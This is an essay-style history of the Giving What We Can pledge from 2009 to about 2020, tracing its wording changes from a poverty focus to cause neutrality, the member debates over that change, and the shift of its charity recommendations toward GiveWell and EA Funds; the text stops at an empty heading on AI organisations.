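# The Giving What We Can pledge and its charity recommendations, from global poverty to cause neutrality, 2009 to 2026

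## A pledge to fight poverty, 2009 to mid-2014

The organisation Giving What We Can (GWWC) asks people to pledge publicly to give at least ten percent of their income to whoever can do the most good with it, and recommends where to give. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, launched it there in November 2009. The pledge is not legally binding. According to GWWC's *Our history*, more than 12,000 people have joined and given over $377 million. For its first five years, the pledge covered only giving to help people in developing countries; GWWC opened it to any cause around the end of 2014. The recommendations changed later and more slowly, so a change in one is poor evidence of a change in the other.

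GWWC developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find what helps others most, and to do it. Many people in the movement hold to cause neutrality, which means choosing whom to help by how much one can help them, with no prior commitment to a cause. Some of them have concluded that the best use of money is to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pledge to fight poverty fits poorly with both ideas, and some GWWC members felt this well before the wording changed.

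### Singer's argument and the ten percent

Peter Singer made the moral case in 1972, before the organisation existed, in an essay on famine and affluence. His premise, as Pummer sets it out in *Risky Giving*, is that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything nearly as important morally, it is wrong not to. In Singer's example, a child is drowning in a shallow pond, and anyone walking past ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thinks people with money to spare are in much the same position towards people in extreme poverty.

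Ord told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that one of Singer's papers first inspired him. Friends also needled him when he argued about ethics as an undergraduate, usually by asking why he didn't just give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his arguments led to an absurd conclusion, but Ord recalled in Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* that the conclusion came to look more and more sensible.

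Ord explained his calculations in an interview a few days after the launch, Cherwell's *Dr. Toby Ord* (2009). He earned £33,000 a year, had capped his spending at £20,000, and expected to earn about £1.5 million before retiring, of which he could give away £1 million. Britain's health service would pay up to about £30,000 for a treatment that gave one extra year of healthy life. In poorer countries, Ord found programmes that did the same for a tenth of that, a hundredth, and so on down to about £2. At £2 a year, £1 million buys 500,000 years of healthy life. He argued that the benefits of giving more and choosing a more effective programme multiply, so someone who gives ten times as much to a programme a hundred times as effective does a thousand times as much good.

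Read strictly, Singer's premise requires more than ten percent, since someone on a comfortable salary could give far more before losing anything comparable to a life. Ord himself planned to do so. The lower figure came out of his academic work on consequentialism, the view that we should judge what we do by its results. *Giving What We Can*, a University of Oxford case study of the influence of its philosophers' research, reports that Ord had concluded it was more important to assess a person's long-term commitments than their individual acts. It is much easier to say that a non-donor should have had a standing policy of giving than to identify a particular evening out they should have skipped. Ten percent made a workable policy because people could meet it in public, religious tithing had made the number familiar, and it left the giver a fixed allowance to spend without guilt.

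Ord launched GWWC at Balliol College on 14 November 2009 with his wife, Bernadette Young, then a doctor in training, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. GWWC had 23 founding members, according to its tenth-anniversary account (Giving What We Can, 2019), and Singer was one of them. The organization also counts the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer among those who joined at the start, and Ord had persuaded the philosopher Thomas Pogge to join as well.

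Ord said that 45 more people asked to sign up within days. Not all of them can have joined, since there were 64 members a year later. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported 80 members not long afterwards. Cherwell's *Professor inspires wave of charitable donations* reported that membership had reached 296 by early 2013 and that students had made over 40 percent of the pledges. A student version of the pledge asked for one percent until graduation.

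### What GWWC recommended

In these years GWWC recommended health charities serving very poor people. At the launch Alan Fenwick of Imperial College spoke about the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections, and Ord handed him a cheque for £10,000. Ord also meant to give to Stop TB and the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition. By early 2013 GWWC recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and Deworm the World. Its researchers drew on health economics and randomised trials to compare charities by the healthy years of life each pound bought.

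Deworming is a good example of the reasoning. Ord estimated that between 1.2 and 1.4 billion people carried soil-transmitted worms. Treatment is easy, and in many regions nearly everyone is infected, which makes each treatment much cheaper.

Ord, GWWC's founder, said in 2009 that he favoured health because it seemed both effective and open to analysis, whereas in other areas he worried that the harms of aid might outweigh the benefits. Even then, he was willing to weigh uncertain, large-scale efforts, including political ones, against bed nets and pills, as long as they helped the poor. He thought lobbying to abolish the European Union's farm subsidies would do tremendous good if it worked, but he couldn't see how to estimate the chance that one person's donations would change the outcome.

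Members did not have to follow the recommendations. They promised to give wherever they believed the money would achieve the most, which made the exact wording of the pledge important.

### Dating the wording

GWWC did not keep a public log of changes to the pledge in these years, so the dates come mostly from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. These copies don't show when text was added, so a change can only be dated to the period between the last copy with the old text and the first with the new. That period can be months long if the archive rarely saved the page.

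The blogger Jeff Kaufman went through the captures this way in *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) and found five versions of the text. He discloses that his wife had been GWWC's president. His earliest capture is from 26 July 2011, about twenty months after the launch.

Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity*, published on the day of the launch, printed the whole pledge. It matches the 2011 text almost word for word, except that members promised to fight poverty "in the developing world" rather than "in developing countries". Philanthropy Impact's launch report also has the 2009 phrase, but this is weak confirmation because the two reports share a long quotation from Ord and probably drew on the same press release. The difference in wording doesn't change the pledge's focus, which was poverty from the day it launched.

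The next version appeared between 8 February and 3 June 2014. The opening stayed as it was, with its reference to doing good in the developing world, and so did the ten percent. The differences are these:

| Part of the pledge | Capture of 26 July 2011 | In place by 3 June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| How long | "from today until the day I retire" | "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire" |
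| What the money is for | "to fight poverty in developing countries" | "to help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" |
| In what spirit | "freely, openly, and without regret" | "freely, openly, and sincerely" |

Kaufman could find no public discussion of this change and asked readers to send him any they knew of. GWWC likely revised the pledge when it relaunched its website on 7 April 2014, but this is a guess. Giving What We Can's *Welcome to our new website!* (2014) thanks Peter Orr, a volunteer or colleague, for writing all the new copy. It covers the new calculator and the trial pledge, but not the wording of the main pledge. The ten posts on the Giving What We Can blog from that day to 15 May have titles about malaria, foreign aid and living on very little money, and none of them announces a new pledge.

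### What the new words let in

The largest change is from fighting poverty to helping people. A bed net that keeps a child from dying of malaria helps the child, but it is less clear that it fights poverty, since the family may be just as poor afterwards. Kaufman lists such life-saving work among the things the new text brought in, along with projects that take a long time to produce results. But GWWC had already been recommending the Against Malaria Foundation under the old text, so this part of the change matched the wording to existing practice.

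"People" still left out animals, and "in developing countries" still limited which people counted. Kaufman reads the 2014 text as allowing gifts to reduce existential risk only if the donor thinks they are the best option, counting only the benefit to people in developing countries. This restriction is looser than it sounds, because most of humanity lives in those countries, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people there too.

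GWWC's Michelle Hutchinson explained the pledge's phrase about the years to come in October 2014, when she asked for comments on the cause-neutral wording. In *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, Hutchinson (2014) wrote that the existing pledge "already explicitly includes people who will live in the future". She added in the discussion under the post that GWWC had spent quite a while on the phrase, trying to make the point without philosophers' jargon.

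The wording did not make the reference to future generations clear. One reader thought the phrase referred to donating in future years. Another thought "now" might oblige a student to give ten percent immediately. A third pointed out that if the phrase described when members would give, it was redundant, because the pledge already covered the rest of their lives. Someone suggested that removing the comma might fix the problem. The phrase can grammatically be read either way, and a person who took the pledge in mid-2014 could easily have missed that it now covered future generations.

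The other two edits changed less. The old text had also bound people for life if they never retired, so the new phrase mostly clarified how long the commitment lasted. But GWWC's guidance let people who could no longer keep the pledge give up their membership and rejoin later. In the last line, "sincerely" is perhaps easier to promise than "without regret", which can sound like a prediction of one's future feelings.

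### Existential-risk gifts under a poverty pledge

Some members were already giving to reduce existential risk. In the same discussion, a commenter claimed that GWWC had counted such gifts towards the pledge since at least 2011. The commenter added that many members gave to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and that MIRI appeared in a chart of members' donations far down GWWC's front page.

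Hutchinson objected to the word "many". GWWC had 644 members at the time, and MIRI ranked 42nd of the 43 charities listed by how much members had given. She said the list recorded where the money had gone and was not an endorsement. Members could give anywhere that fitted a sincere interpretation of the pledge.

Her figures rank MIRI by money, so they don't show how many members gave to it, and they cover only one organisation. Hutchinson also mentioned members who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studies threats to humanity's long-term future, and believed that GWWC had had such members for many years. Ord worked at the institute, which had helped GWWC with administration and events. The total may well have been small. The commenter offered no document to support the date, but Hutchinson's recollection supports it.

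If the date is right, GWWC was already accepting these gifts before the 2014 text, when the pledge was still about fighting poverty. It could do so because it left the judgement to the donor. Hutchinson gave the example of a person who thinks biological terrorism is the biggest risk facing the poor. That person could join, give to an organisation working against it, and keep the pledge in good faith, even though GWWC did not evaluate charities of that kind. The 2014 text made this reasoning less strained.

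Few people outside GWWC seem to have understood this. One commenter said they would not take the pledge unless it changed, then withdrew the remark after learning that donations to prevent future catastrophes already counted. Another supported a change and admitted that they had used the ambiguity to fund work on existential risk.

A third commenter thought the reading was too much of a stretch to rely on. The commenter argued that someone who cares mainly about the very distant future may have quite different priorities from someone thinking about the next century or two, and that on most definitions there will be no "developing countries" to help in the distant future. The commenter also thought an ordinary listener would not take the words that way, and expected many people to see the reading as deliberate misrepresentation. They did not want to have to defend it when discussing their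 own giving.

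## The change to a cause-neutral pledge, October 2014 to early 2015

Hutchinson consulted GWWC's members before asking anyone else. She sent them a document with the new wording, the reasons for it, the alternatives and the staff's worries, and collected comments through the members' Facebook group and two mailing lists. The consultation had probably begun by the summer of 2014, because she later mentioned receiving an email of comments then.

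On 22 October she posted the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, with the document attached. This time she mainly wanted to know whether a neutral pledge would persuade outsiders to join, which members couldn't tell her because they had all been willing to sign the narrower text. At least half a dozen people replied that they would join or would be more likely to. One person who had been thinking of joining said they probably wouldn't if the pledge changed.

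Hutchinson said in the discussion that the members' replies had split about evenly, but gave no numbers. A forum user called Arrowind remembered a lot of unhappiness in the Facebook group about what members saw as a big rebranding, and suspected that GWWC planned to push the change through anyway. Hutchinson denied this and said the replies had convinced GWWC to keep its mission and branding and to discuss the pledge much more before deciding. Her post had already said that the staff and trustees were all inclined to make the change.

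It is hard to tell whether the even split reflected the views of the whole membership. Jess Whittlestone, who supported the change, expected opponents to be more likely to write. Someone else had the opposite experience, finding it awkward to disagree and much easier to say "Great!"

GWWC adopted the new pledge in early December. The captures in *GWWC Pledge History* fit this date, showing the old text on 27 November and the new text by 7 January 2015. The new wording applied to people joining from then on. Hutchinson's document had said that existing members would be able to choose whether to switch.

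### The new wording and three donors

GWWC changed two phrases in the pledge. It deleted "in the developing world" from the first sentence, so that members now recognise that part of their income can do "a significant amount of good". In the second sentence, it replaced "to help people in developing countries" with "to improve the lives of others". It kept the ten percent figure, the length of the commitment and the closing line.

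GWWC adopted the October draft word for word. It did not add the clause it had considered about the evidence that some organisations are far more effective than others, or make any of the changes forum readers had suggested, such as italicising "most" in "most effectively". It also kept the comma that had led people to misread the phrase about the years to come.

The table applies the three wordings to three donors, each of whom sincerely believes that their choice is the best use of the money.

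| What the donor funds | July 2011: "to fight poverty in developing countries" | Early 2014: "to help people in developing countries" | December 2014: "to improve the lives of others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Yes in practice, although nets save lives more clearly than they reduce poverty | Yes | Yes |
| Farm animal welfare | No | No, because animals are not people | Yes, because GWWC counted animals among the "others" |
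| Reducing risks from AI | Only as a way of protecting the poor, which GWWC seems to have accepted | Yes, if it does the most for people in developing countries, present or future | Yes, without that condition |

GWWC expected the change to matter most to donors whose main concern was factory farming, like the one in the second row. It reasoned that the early-2014 pledge already covered future people, so anyone who gave to prevent catastrophes could sign it. But "people" could not be read to include animals, so donors focused on factory farming could not sign. Several commenters said this was why they had not joined.

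The new wording is also stricter in one way, because it asks for the best way to help anyone, while the old pledge asked only for the best way to help people in poor countries. A donor to malaria nets who suspected that animal charities did even more good could easily keep the old pledge but would find the new one harder to keep. Hutchinson stressed that members had to believe their charity was the most effective, not merely effective. GWWC accepted any sincere interpretation, so the stricter wording probably troubled few people.

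### GWWC's case for a single pledge

MacAskill and Singer were each about to publish a book on effective altruism. Hutchinson thought the books might make the idea much more mainstream, but worried that people would adopt the label without changing what they did. GWWC wanted everyone in the movement to recognise one clear minimum, which was to give ten percent of your income to the most effective charities. By the following spring it was expecting four books on the subject, and a fundraising appeal, *Please support Giving What We Can this Spring* (2015), said that GWWC's focus for the year would be turning the attention into lasting giving.

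To serve as a standard for the whole effective altruism movement, the pledge had to be open to people who supported any of its causes. Hutchinson argued that if each cause had its own pledge, newcomers would think they had to commit to a single cause, which she saw as contrary to effective altruism. Someone might begin with poverty and later conclude that ending factory farming would do more good. Under separate pledges, they would have to leave GWWC and join another organisation, even though they were giving as much as before and choosing charities in the same way.

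One commenter argued that people who have understood how much charities differ are unlikely to forget it, but may well find it hard to keep giving as much. If so, the pledge is mostly useful for holding people to the amount they promised, and GWWC could stop specifying a cause without losing much.

GWWC already had online dashboards where members recorded their gifts, a membership database, newsletters and a reputation built over five years. Hutchinson thought that having a staff member talk individually to people considering the pledge had made a big difference.

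In a popular comment, one reader questioned how much good the change would do. Many of the people who said they would sign a neutral pledge seemed to be giving already, so their joining would move little new money. The reader also argued that the focus on poverty was good at attracting people for whom joining would be a real change, and that a vaguer pledge might attract fewer of them. Hutchinson agreed that signing up existing donors was likely to have minimal direct benefit, but she wanted them to join because the pledge could become a standard action only if most of the movement supported it. Another reader said that a pledge might also make existing donors more likely to keep giving, which is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for it.

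### The promise to keep the focus on poverty

Hutchinson promised that only the pledge would change. GWWC would keep its mission, vision, values and branding, and its website and events would still be about extreme poverty. It would still evaluate only charities that fought global poverty, in a broad sense that included some climate charities. Her reasons were that GWWC had a comparative advantage in poverty and that the cause gave people a concrete and motivating focus. Members interested in other causes might get a page on the website, perhaps called "Beyond poverty", that would direct people concerned about animals to Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities.

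GWWC's public language stayed the same at first. Giving What We Can ended its review of 2014 by looking forward to another year of progress "towards eradicating extreme poverty". In a job advertisement the following September, Giving What We Can (2015) described the more than $450 million its members had pledged as money "towards ending poverty". This was no longer strictly true, since some newer members had said they would give to other causes.

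### Would the mission survive?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in the movement, strongly opposed the change, and forum users gave his comment a higher score than Hutchinson's post. He argued that practically everyone who takes morality seriously agrees that it is good to give a lot of money to people in desperate poverty, while the public accepts animal welfare and existential risk far less widely as causes. He thought GWWC could therefore reach people put off by the rest of effective altruism, and that the movement needed them to avoid becoming insular and overconfident.

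Lewis also doubted that a neutral pledge suited a website that was entirely about poverty, never mentioned animal suffering and invited visitors to join the fight against global poverty. He feared that GWWC would gradually weaken its mission to suit people who thought poverty was a distraction, or keep the mission as a facade while insiders assumed that the important work lay elsewhere. Other commenters gave him some grounds for this fear. One claimed that much of the management of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a closely connected organisation in Oxford, thought other causes more important than poverty. Another said that people focused on existential risk commonly saw poverty as a good introduction that recruits would later move on from.

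Hutchinson replied that GWWC could admit that other causes might be very effective without weakening its message about poverty. Some members already gave to the Future of Humanity Institute or to Cool Earth, a rainforest charity, and this had not distracted GWWC. She thought it unfair to suggest that these members didn't care about extreme poverty, and expected people who joined under the new pledge to care about it too.

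Her evidence is weaker than it looks. By her own account, these donors were a small minority, and the discussion showed that many readers didn't know GWWC counted the donors' gifts. The public could hardly have been put off by something it didn't know about, and it might react differently to an openly neutral pledge.

A member who posted as AlasdairGives had joined because GWWC was committed to one cause and was not "a club for EA types in general". He thought the change would let causes that were more contested benefit from the reputation GWWC had earned by fighting poverty. One commenter replied that the causes were not really competing, since their supporters all wanted to save lives and disagreed only about how. AlasdairGives answered that this general aim was not why he had joined. He wanted charities that demonstrably help people alive today, rejected the philosophical case for animal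 charities, and did not want his membership to lend credibility to either animal or far-future work. He said he would probably leave if GWWC came to stand for all three causes. Another commenter pointed out that causes do compete for time and money.

AlasdairGives thought almost anyone could sign the new pledge. Many people sincerely believe that the best way to help others is to give a tenth of their income to spread their religion, and nothing in "improve the lives of others" excludes them. A supporter of the change answered that someone with bizarre beliefs about how to help the poor could sign the old pledge too. That is correct, but under the old wording the member at least had to explain how the gift helped people in developing countries. Under the new wording, GWWC would have to rely more on its website, recommendations and conversations with members to convey what it meant by "effective".

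He also predicted that GWWC's research would follow its membership, and asked why GWWC would go on studying only one cause if many new members gave to others. Hutchinson did not expect pressure to broaden the research, because almost everyone interested in effective altruism agreed that the world neglected people in developing countries, even if they ranked another cause higher. GWWC did broaden its focus in later years to include animal welfare and the long-term future, as one of its staff told the University of Oxford (2022). That fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that pressure from new members was the reason.

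### Two pledges, or a registry

Several opponents agreed that the movement needed a cause-neutral way to commit to giving, and objected only to using GWWC's pledge for it. One suggestion was to keep the poverty pledge unchanged and link from GWWC's website to a separate "effective altruism pledge". Hutchinson thought two such similar pledges would confuse people. GWWC had once offered a second pledge, Give More Tomorrow, for people who wanted to commit to giving once they had a pay rise or a first job, but it never caught on and mostly caused confusion. GWWC could have made the neutral pledge harder to find, but then fewer people would have seen members declaring it in public, which was much of the pledge's purpose.

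Give More Tomorrow is a slightly odd precedent for a second pledge covering other causes. It differed from the main pledge in when people would start giving, and it may have failed because few people get excited about promising to do something later. A second pledge for other causes would have met a demand that people expressed in the discussion.

Tom Ash and others had already launched an alternative in May 2014, a donation registry meant partly for people who did not want to sign a poverty pledge. Anyone could use it to publish their giving plans, for any cause and any amount. Hutchinson considered the registry useful but thought it served a different purpose, since it had no common benchmark and no organised community behind it. Ash agreed that a fixed ten percent made a clearer message and a better story for the media, but he didn't see why only GWWC could build a community around a cause-neutral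 commitment.

Hutchinson had also discussed having another group, Effective Altruism Outreach, run the pledge, but that group wasn't interested. A critic argued that GWWC's advantages as a host were smaller than she thought, because GWWC could share its software and another organisation could hire someone to talk to potential members. The critic added that GWWC was known specifically as an anti-poverty organisation, so using its reputation for other causes would mean building a new one while devaluing the old. Hutchinson replied that members often told GWWC they had joined because of its credible community and its research. This is good evidence that the community was hard to copy, but not that people would have valued it as much without the focus on poverty.

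### Promising one cause for life

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, thought the discussion of GWWC's image had missed a more direct problem. If the early-2014 pledge meant what it appeared to, anyone who signed it committed a tenth of their income to one cause for the rest of their working life. He argued that nobody who is open to evidence and reasonably humble about their own judgement should do that, least of all young people, who made up much of GWWC's audience. They might be right to support poverty charities now and still have good reason to change their minds in ten years.

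A member could avoid this by reading the pledge more loosely and counting work on the far future as help for developing countries. Christiano commented that this reading was too much of a stretch to defend in public. With the December text, far-future donors no longer had to choose between a promise they might come to regret and an interpretation they would be embarrassed to explain.

Christiano would probably not have signed it either. He was already giving well over ten percent, but he wasn't confident that donating would always be the best way for him to do good. He thought that even a modest chance of one day having a better use for the money outweighed the benefits of pledging. This extends the same argument to any lifelong pledge of money. GWWC accepted that people should be free to change their minds about the cause, but it still wanted them to settle the amount in advance.

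### Who joined

Giving What We Can had 391 members at the end of 2013 and over 800 a year later, according to its review of 2014. The sum members had pledged rose from $147 million to $344 million. Most of the $344 million was promised from future income; by then, members and other donors had given a little over $5 million.

The new wording cannot explain most of this growth. Hutchinson put the membership at 644 on 23 October, so more than half of the year's new members had joined before GWWC changed the pledge. Membership then surged in December, when Ravi Patel, a medical student at Cambridge, and Luke Llott, another member, ran a Facebook event encouraging people to take the pledge as a New Year's resolution.

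Alison Woodman, who became GWWC's Director of Community in early 2015, later worked out where the new members had come from. In December and January, 83 people joined after responding to the Facebook event with "attend" or "maybe". Seven of them, about 8 percent, said they intended to give to causes other than poverty. About seven more people with such plans joined in those months without a link to the event. Woodman concluded that the new wording had a noticeable effect but that the event accounted for more of the surge. She guessed that most people who came through the event didn't know the pledge had changed.

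GWWC's accounts differ on whether the event was connected to the change in the pledge. According to the review of 2014, Patel and Llott organised it "in light of this change". Woodman said the timing was a coincidence and GWWC had not heard from Patel beforehand. If the review is right, the new pledge indirectly helped bring in members who had never heard of it.

Woodman's count of fourteen or so people is also an imperfect measure of the change. Some of them might have signed the old pledge, particularly any who cared about future risks. The count doesn't separate that group from donors to animal charities, so it can't be used to test GWWC's expectation that the change would matter most for animals. It also leaves out people who joined because the pledge was neutral but planned to give to poverty charities. Hutchinson knew of a couple of these, who wanted to be sure they could keep a lifelong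 promise if a better cause turned up. Nobody could count the people whom the new wording put off.

The figures record what people intended when they joined, and GWWC often couldn't tell what they later gave. Woodman wrote that GWWC lacked donation data from around two fifths of its members.

### The worry about diluted membership

A forum user called Dale suspected that GWWC was growing by accepting less committed people. Since the spring of 2013 it had let people join online instead of mailing a signed form, and now it had widened the pledge as well. Dale compared this to a struggling bank that starts lending to riskier borrowers, which makes its numbers look good for a while but leads to losses later. To check, he asked GWWC to publish, for each year's new members, how many had given their ten percent, how many were students or otherwise excused, how many had fallen short and how many hadn't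 replied.

Hutchinson disagreed that people who joined under the new pledge were of lower quality. She thought someone who gives to animal charities because they believe it helps their fellow creatures most is just as serious as someone who gives to fight poverty. Dale answered that he was mainly worried about dropouts, whatever cause they supported. Another commenter thought a broader pledge should if anything have fewer dropouts, because members who change their minds about causes can still keep it. Dale joked that a broad enough pledge would be impossible to break.

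The data they needed did not exist. GWWC estimated that between 45 and 80 percent of members had kept the pledge in 2014, a range wide enough to hide a large difference between older and newer members. GWWC later conceded part of Dale's point in *Our Mistakes* (2021), admitting that it had encouraged student groups to run pledge drives between 2014 and 2017 and that some people had taken the pledge at a young age without seriously thinking it through. It blamed the way it had recruited them and did not mention the cause-neutral wording.

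## A neutral pledge beside poverty recommendations, 2015 to 2021

On 5 December 2014, in Giving What We Can's *Our recommended charities for the year* (2014), Hutchinson recommended the same four charities as before: the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, Deworm the World and Project Healthy Children, which helps governments add vitamins and minerals to staple foods. All four worked on the health of very poor people. Hutchinson celebrated the growth in membership but did not mention the new pledge, which GWWC opened to any cause at about that time.

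The list was the same a year later. Giving What We Can (2015) answered doubts about whether deworming works, whether people use malaria nets for fishing, and whether a large foundation would fill the charities' funding gaps anyway. Donors ask these questions once they have decided to fight poverty. Someone who joined to support animal charities would have found nothing there to help them choose one.

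GWWC also relied on GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good with the money they receive, for its list. Three of the four charities were GiveWell's top three. GWWC added the fourth, Project Healthy Children, itself and admitted knowing less about it than about the others.

### Choosing impartially and deciding who counts

Hutchinson addressed the mismatch between the pledge and the recommendations in 2016. She granted that GWWC's website and talks were mostly about global poverty, but maintained that the organisation was cause neutral. As an example of giving that is not cause neutral, she described a gift she might make to a group campaigning for same-sex weddings in Church of England churches. Her family had all married in the same parish church, and she was outraged that her younger sibling could not. But she thought the change would be expensive to achieve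 and would improve lives less than cheaper programmes would, so she would be giving because of her personal connection to the cause.

She then argued that choosing impartially is different from deciding whose welfare counts. Two donors can both follow the evidence and still pick different charities because only one of them gives weight to animals or to people not yet born. GWWC asked its members to be impartial but let them decide whose welfare counts. Members disagreed about whether people in the far future mattered as much as people alive today.

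Hutchinson did not apply the distinction consistently. She also described cause neutrality as a matter of degree, and considered a donor only partly cause-neutral if they would support any organisation that helps humans but none that helps animals. By her own distinction, that donor might be fully impartial but not think that animals count.

The distinction also does little to explain GWWC's recommendations. It shows how someone who cares only about people alive today could choose malaria nets without bias. But Hutchinson wrote that GWWC wanted a world in which everyone, including animals, is happy and fulfilled, and an organisation with that aim needs another reason to recommend only health charities. One reader suggested that most people already accept that human lives matter equally, while the claims of animals and future people are more controversial. GWWC could therefore work with the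 values its audience already had, and other groups could advise everyone else. Hutchinson planned a second post on how GWWC fitted alongside those groups.

### The merger of July 2016

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had been GWWC's parent organisation since 2012 but had let its projects largely run themselves. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) announced that GWWC and three other teams would merge under single management, with himself as chief executive. Hutchinson would move from running GWWC to helping set up a research institute in Oxford. MacAskill's reasons were mostly practical. The teams had duplicated each other's work, joint decisions were slow, and outsiders tended to treat CEA as one organisation anyway.

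GWWC kept its name, website and pledge. But MacAskill listed among the merged organisation's aims a greater focus on cause neutrality "rather than a focus on global poverty", and on ways of doing good besides donating. Less than two years earlier, Hutchinson had promised that GWWC's own mission would stay the same.

The merger also ended GWWC's separate list of charities. Within global health, GWWC would now recommend GiveWell's top charities. MacAskill thought that having two similar lists confused donors, and that the researchers could do more good by working on something less close to GiveWell's work. The 2015 list was indeed similar to GiveWell's. But donors stood to lose a second opinion and the occasional recommendation that GiveWell did not make, such as Project Healthy Children.

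The researchers turned to advising major donors, who often had a particular cause in mind, such as disaster preparedness, that GiveWell's top charities didn't cover. For everyone else, MacAskill said only that GWWC might also suggest charities outside global health, with a warning that these had been assessed less thoroughly than GiveWell's choices.

In *Fundraising for 2017*, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it judged its conferences, newsletter and main website partly by how many pledges they produced. It counted 945 new pledges in the year to November 2016, from a base of 1,300 members.

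### From the Trust to Effective Altruism Funds

A legal limit also kept GWWC's donors to poverty charities. Since 2013 many of them had given through the Giving What We Can Trust, which CEA employees had set up so that people in Britain could give tax-efficiently, including to organisations abroad. The Trust's charitable objects, the purposes for which it could legally spend money, covered only global poverty, so donors could not use it to give to an animal charity even if the pledge allowed it.

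The Trust took in £440,000 in 2014 and £1.2 million in 2015. GWWC's members gave less than a third of the 2015 total, so the recommendations evidently influenced many people who had never taken the pledge. The list of charities mattered a great deal to those donors, who were unaffected by the change in the pledge.

At the end of 2016 CEA said it wanted the Trust to support work beyond poverty. The following spring it moved the Trust's activities to CEA, whose charitable purposes were broader, and to a new website called Effective Altruism Funds. Giving What We Can (2017) reported that the Trust had by then received £4.5 million from 3,500 donors. For the time being, regular gifts that followed GWWC's recommendations still went to GiveWell's top charities, because the Trust could not legally send them anywhere else.

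GWWC said it made the move partly because many members gave to causes other than global development and would find it useful to make all their donations in one place. It also wanted to cut administrative costs and track donations better. The first reason gives some support to AlasdairGives's prediction about the effect of a broader membership, although he had expected the effect to show up in GWWC's research.

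The new website also offered pooled funds, in which many donors put in money for a cause and a specialist chooses the grants. MacAskill had proposed these on 8 February 2017 in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). There were four to begin with:

| Fund | Manager | Manager's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Global Development | Elie Hassenfeld | GiveWell |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard | Open Philanthropy Project |
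| Long-Term Future | Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy Project |
| Effective Altruism Community | Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy Project |

The Open Philanthropy Project was already one of the largest funders in these areas. MacAskill chose managers from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell because CEA respected their judgement most and they knew what Open Philanthropy planned to fund and where gaps would remain. This meant that a few people made many of the decisions. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, and MacAskill disclosed that the community fund could make grants to CEA.

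Kerry Vaughan, who wrote the launch post, said CEA would run the funds for three months and then reassess them. Before that reassessment, Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (22 March 2017) recommended the funds to members as possibly a better option than choosing charities themselves. Donors would still decide which cause they valued most, but someone who worked on that cause full time would decide which programmes and charities to support and which of them still needed money.

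GWWC also argued from the worst case, in which Beckstead finds nothing new and gives the money to a group that Open Philanthropy was about to fund. That would free the same amount of Open Philanthropy's money for other uses, in effect adding to its budget. Open Philanthropy's "very tentative, unstable guess" was that its last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. If that guess was right, even a redundant grant would do more good than following GWWC's older advice.

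This should persuade only donors who are happy to let Open Philanthropy choose the cause. Open Philanthropy could spend the money it saves on anything it funds, so a donor who gave to protect the long-term future might end up paying for better conditions on chicken farms. GWWC listed several reasons not to use the funds, including disagreement with a manager's values and a dislike of risk. It asked readers whether they would rather save one life for certain or have a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, which is ten lives on average. People who preferred the certain option might do better to stay with GiveWell's charities.

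### Dating the first long-term recommendation

GWWC said in the March announcement that it had already added the funds to its top charities page, so the page listed animal and long-term options by 22 March 2017. It probably did not list them before 23 July 2016, when MacAskill was still describing charities in other causes as a possible addition. If the funds were the first such options, as seems likely, GWWC added them in the six weeks after 8 February 2017. These dates come from announcements, not archived captures of the page, so they don't establish exactly what a visitor would have seen. Either way, the recommendations expanded to other causes about two years after the pledge did.

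The standard of evidence also differed. GWWC acknowledged that there were no evaluators to help donors find top charities outside global development and animal welfare. It based its case for the Long-Term Future Fund on Beckstead's record. He had advised a large private donor for several years, and an earlier fund he managed had been among the first to support the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. GWWC did not assess the Long-Term Future Fund itself until much later.

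*The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* criticized the fund for having made only one grant by mid-December 2017. GWWC's announcement had not mentioned AI, but donors who followed the recommendation were soon paying for AI work. The fund's November 2018 grants included $40,000 to MIRI, $21,000 for a summer school on AI and $10,000 to Ought, an AI research group.

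### A quiet period, then a new director

Julia Wise became GWWC's president in June 2017. Giving What We Can (2017) published her plans, which included "better reflecting the fact that GWWC is cause-neutral". She evidently thought the website didn't yet reflect this well enough, even with the new funds on it. But Wise also had a second role at CEA, looking after the effective altruism community, and GWWC received little attention in these years. Giving What We Can lists no blog posts between her announcement and April 2019. CEA later listed underinvesting in GWWC as one of its main mistakes.

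To fix this, CEA gave GWWC its own leadership again. In *CEA's plans for 2020*, Max Dalton (2020) wrote that CEA would begin to narrow its focus, and it started looking for someone to run GWWC. In July Giving What We Can (2020) introduced Luke Freeman, who had worked in marketing and technology and had helped lead Effective Altruism Australia. In October he began reporting to CEA's board instead of to Dalton, its executive director. GWWC was now operationally separate and made its own decisions, but it remained legally part of CEA and relied on it for support. It had one full-time post and costs of $61,000 that year.

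Between 7 and 19 September 2020, according to the captures in *GWWC Pledge History*, GWWC replaced the fixed duration and the ten percent in the pledge text with blanks, though the full pledge was still ten percent. GWWC told Kaufman that this allowed it to use one text for commitments that had previously needed separate versions, such as trial pledges for a shorter time or a smaller amount. Between 8 and 13 February 2022, it added a blank for the start date so that people could begin later or count income they had already earned. Neither change affected which causes a member could support, because GWWC kept the 2014 wording about improving the lives of others.

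### Recommending AI organisations

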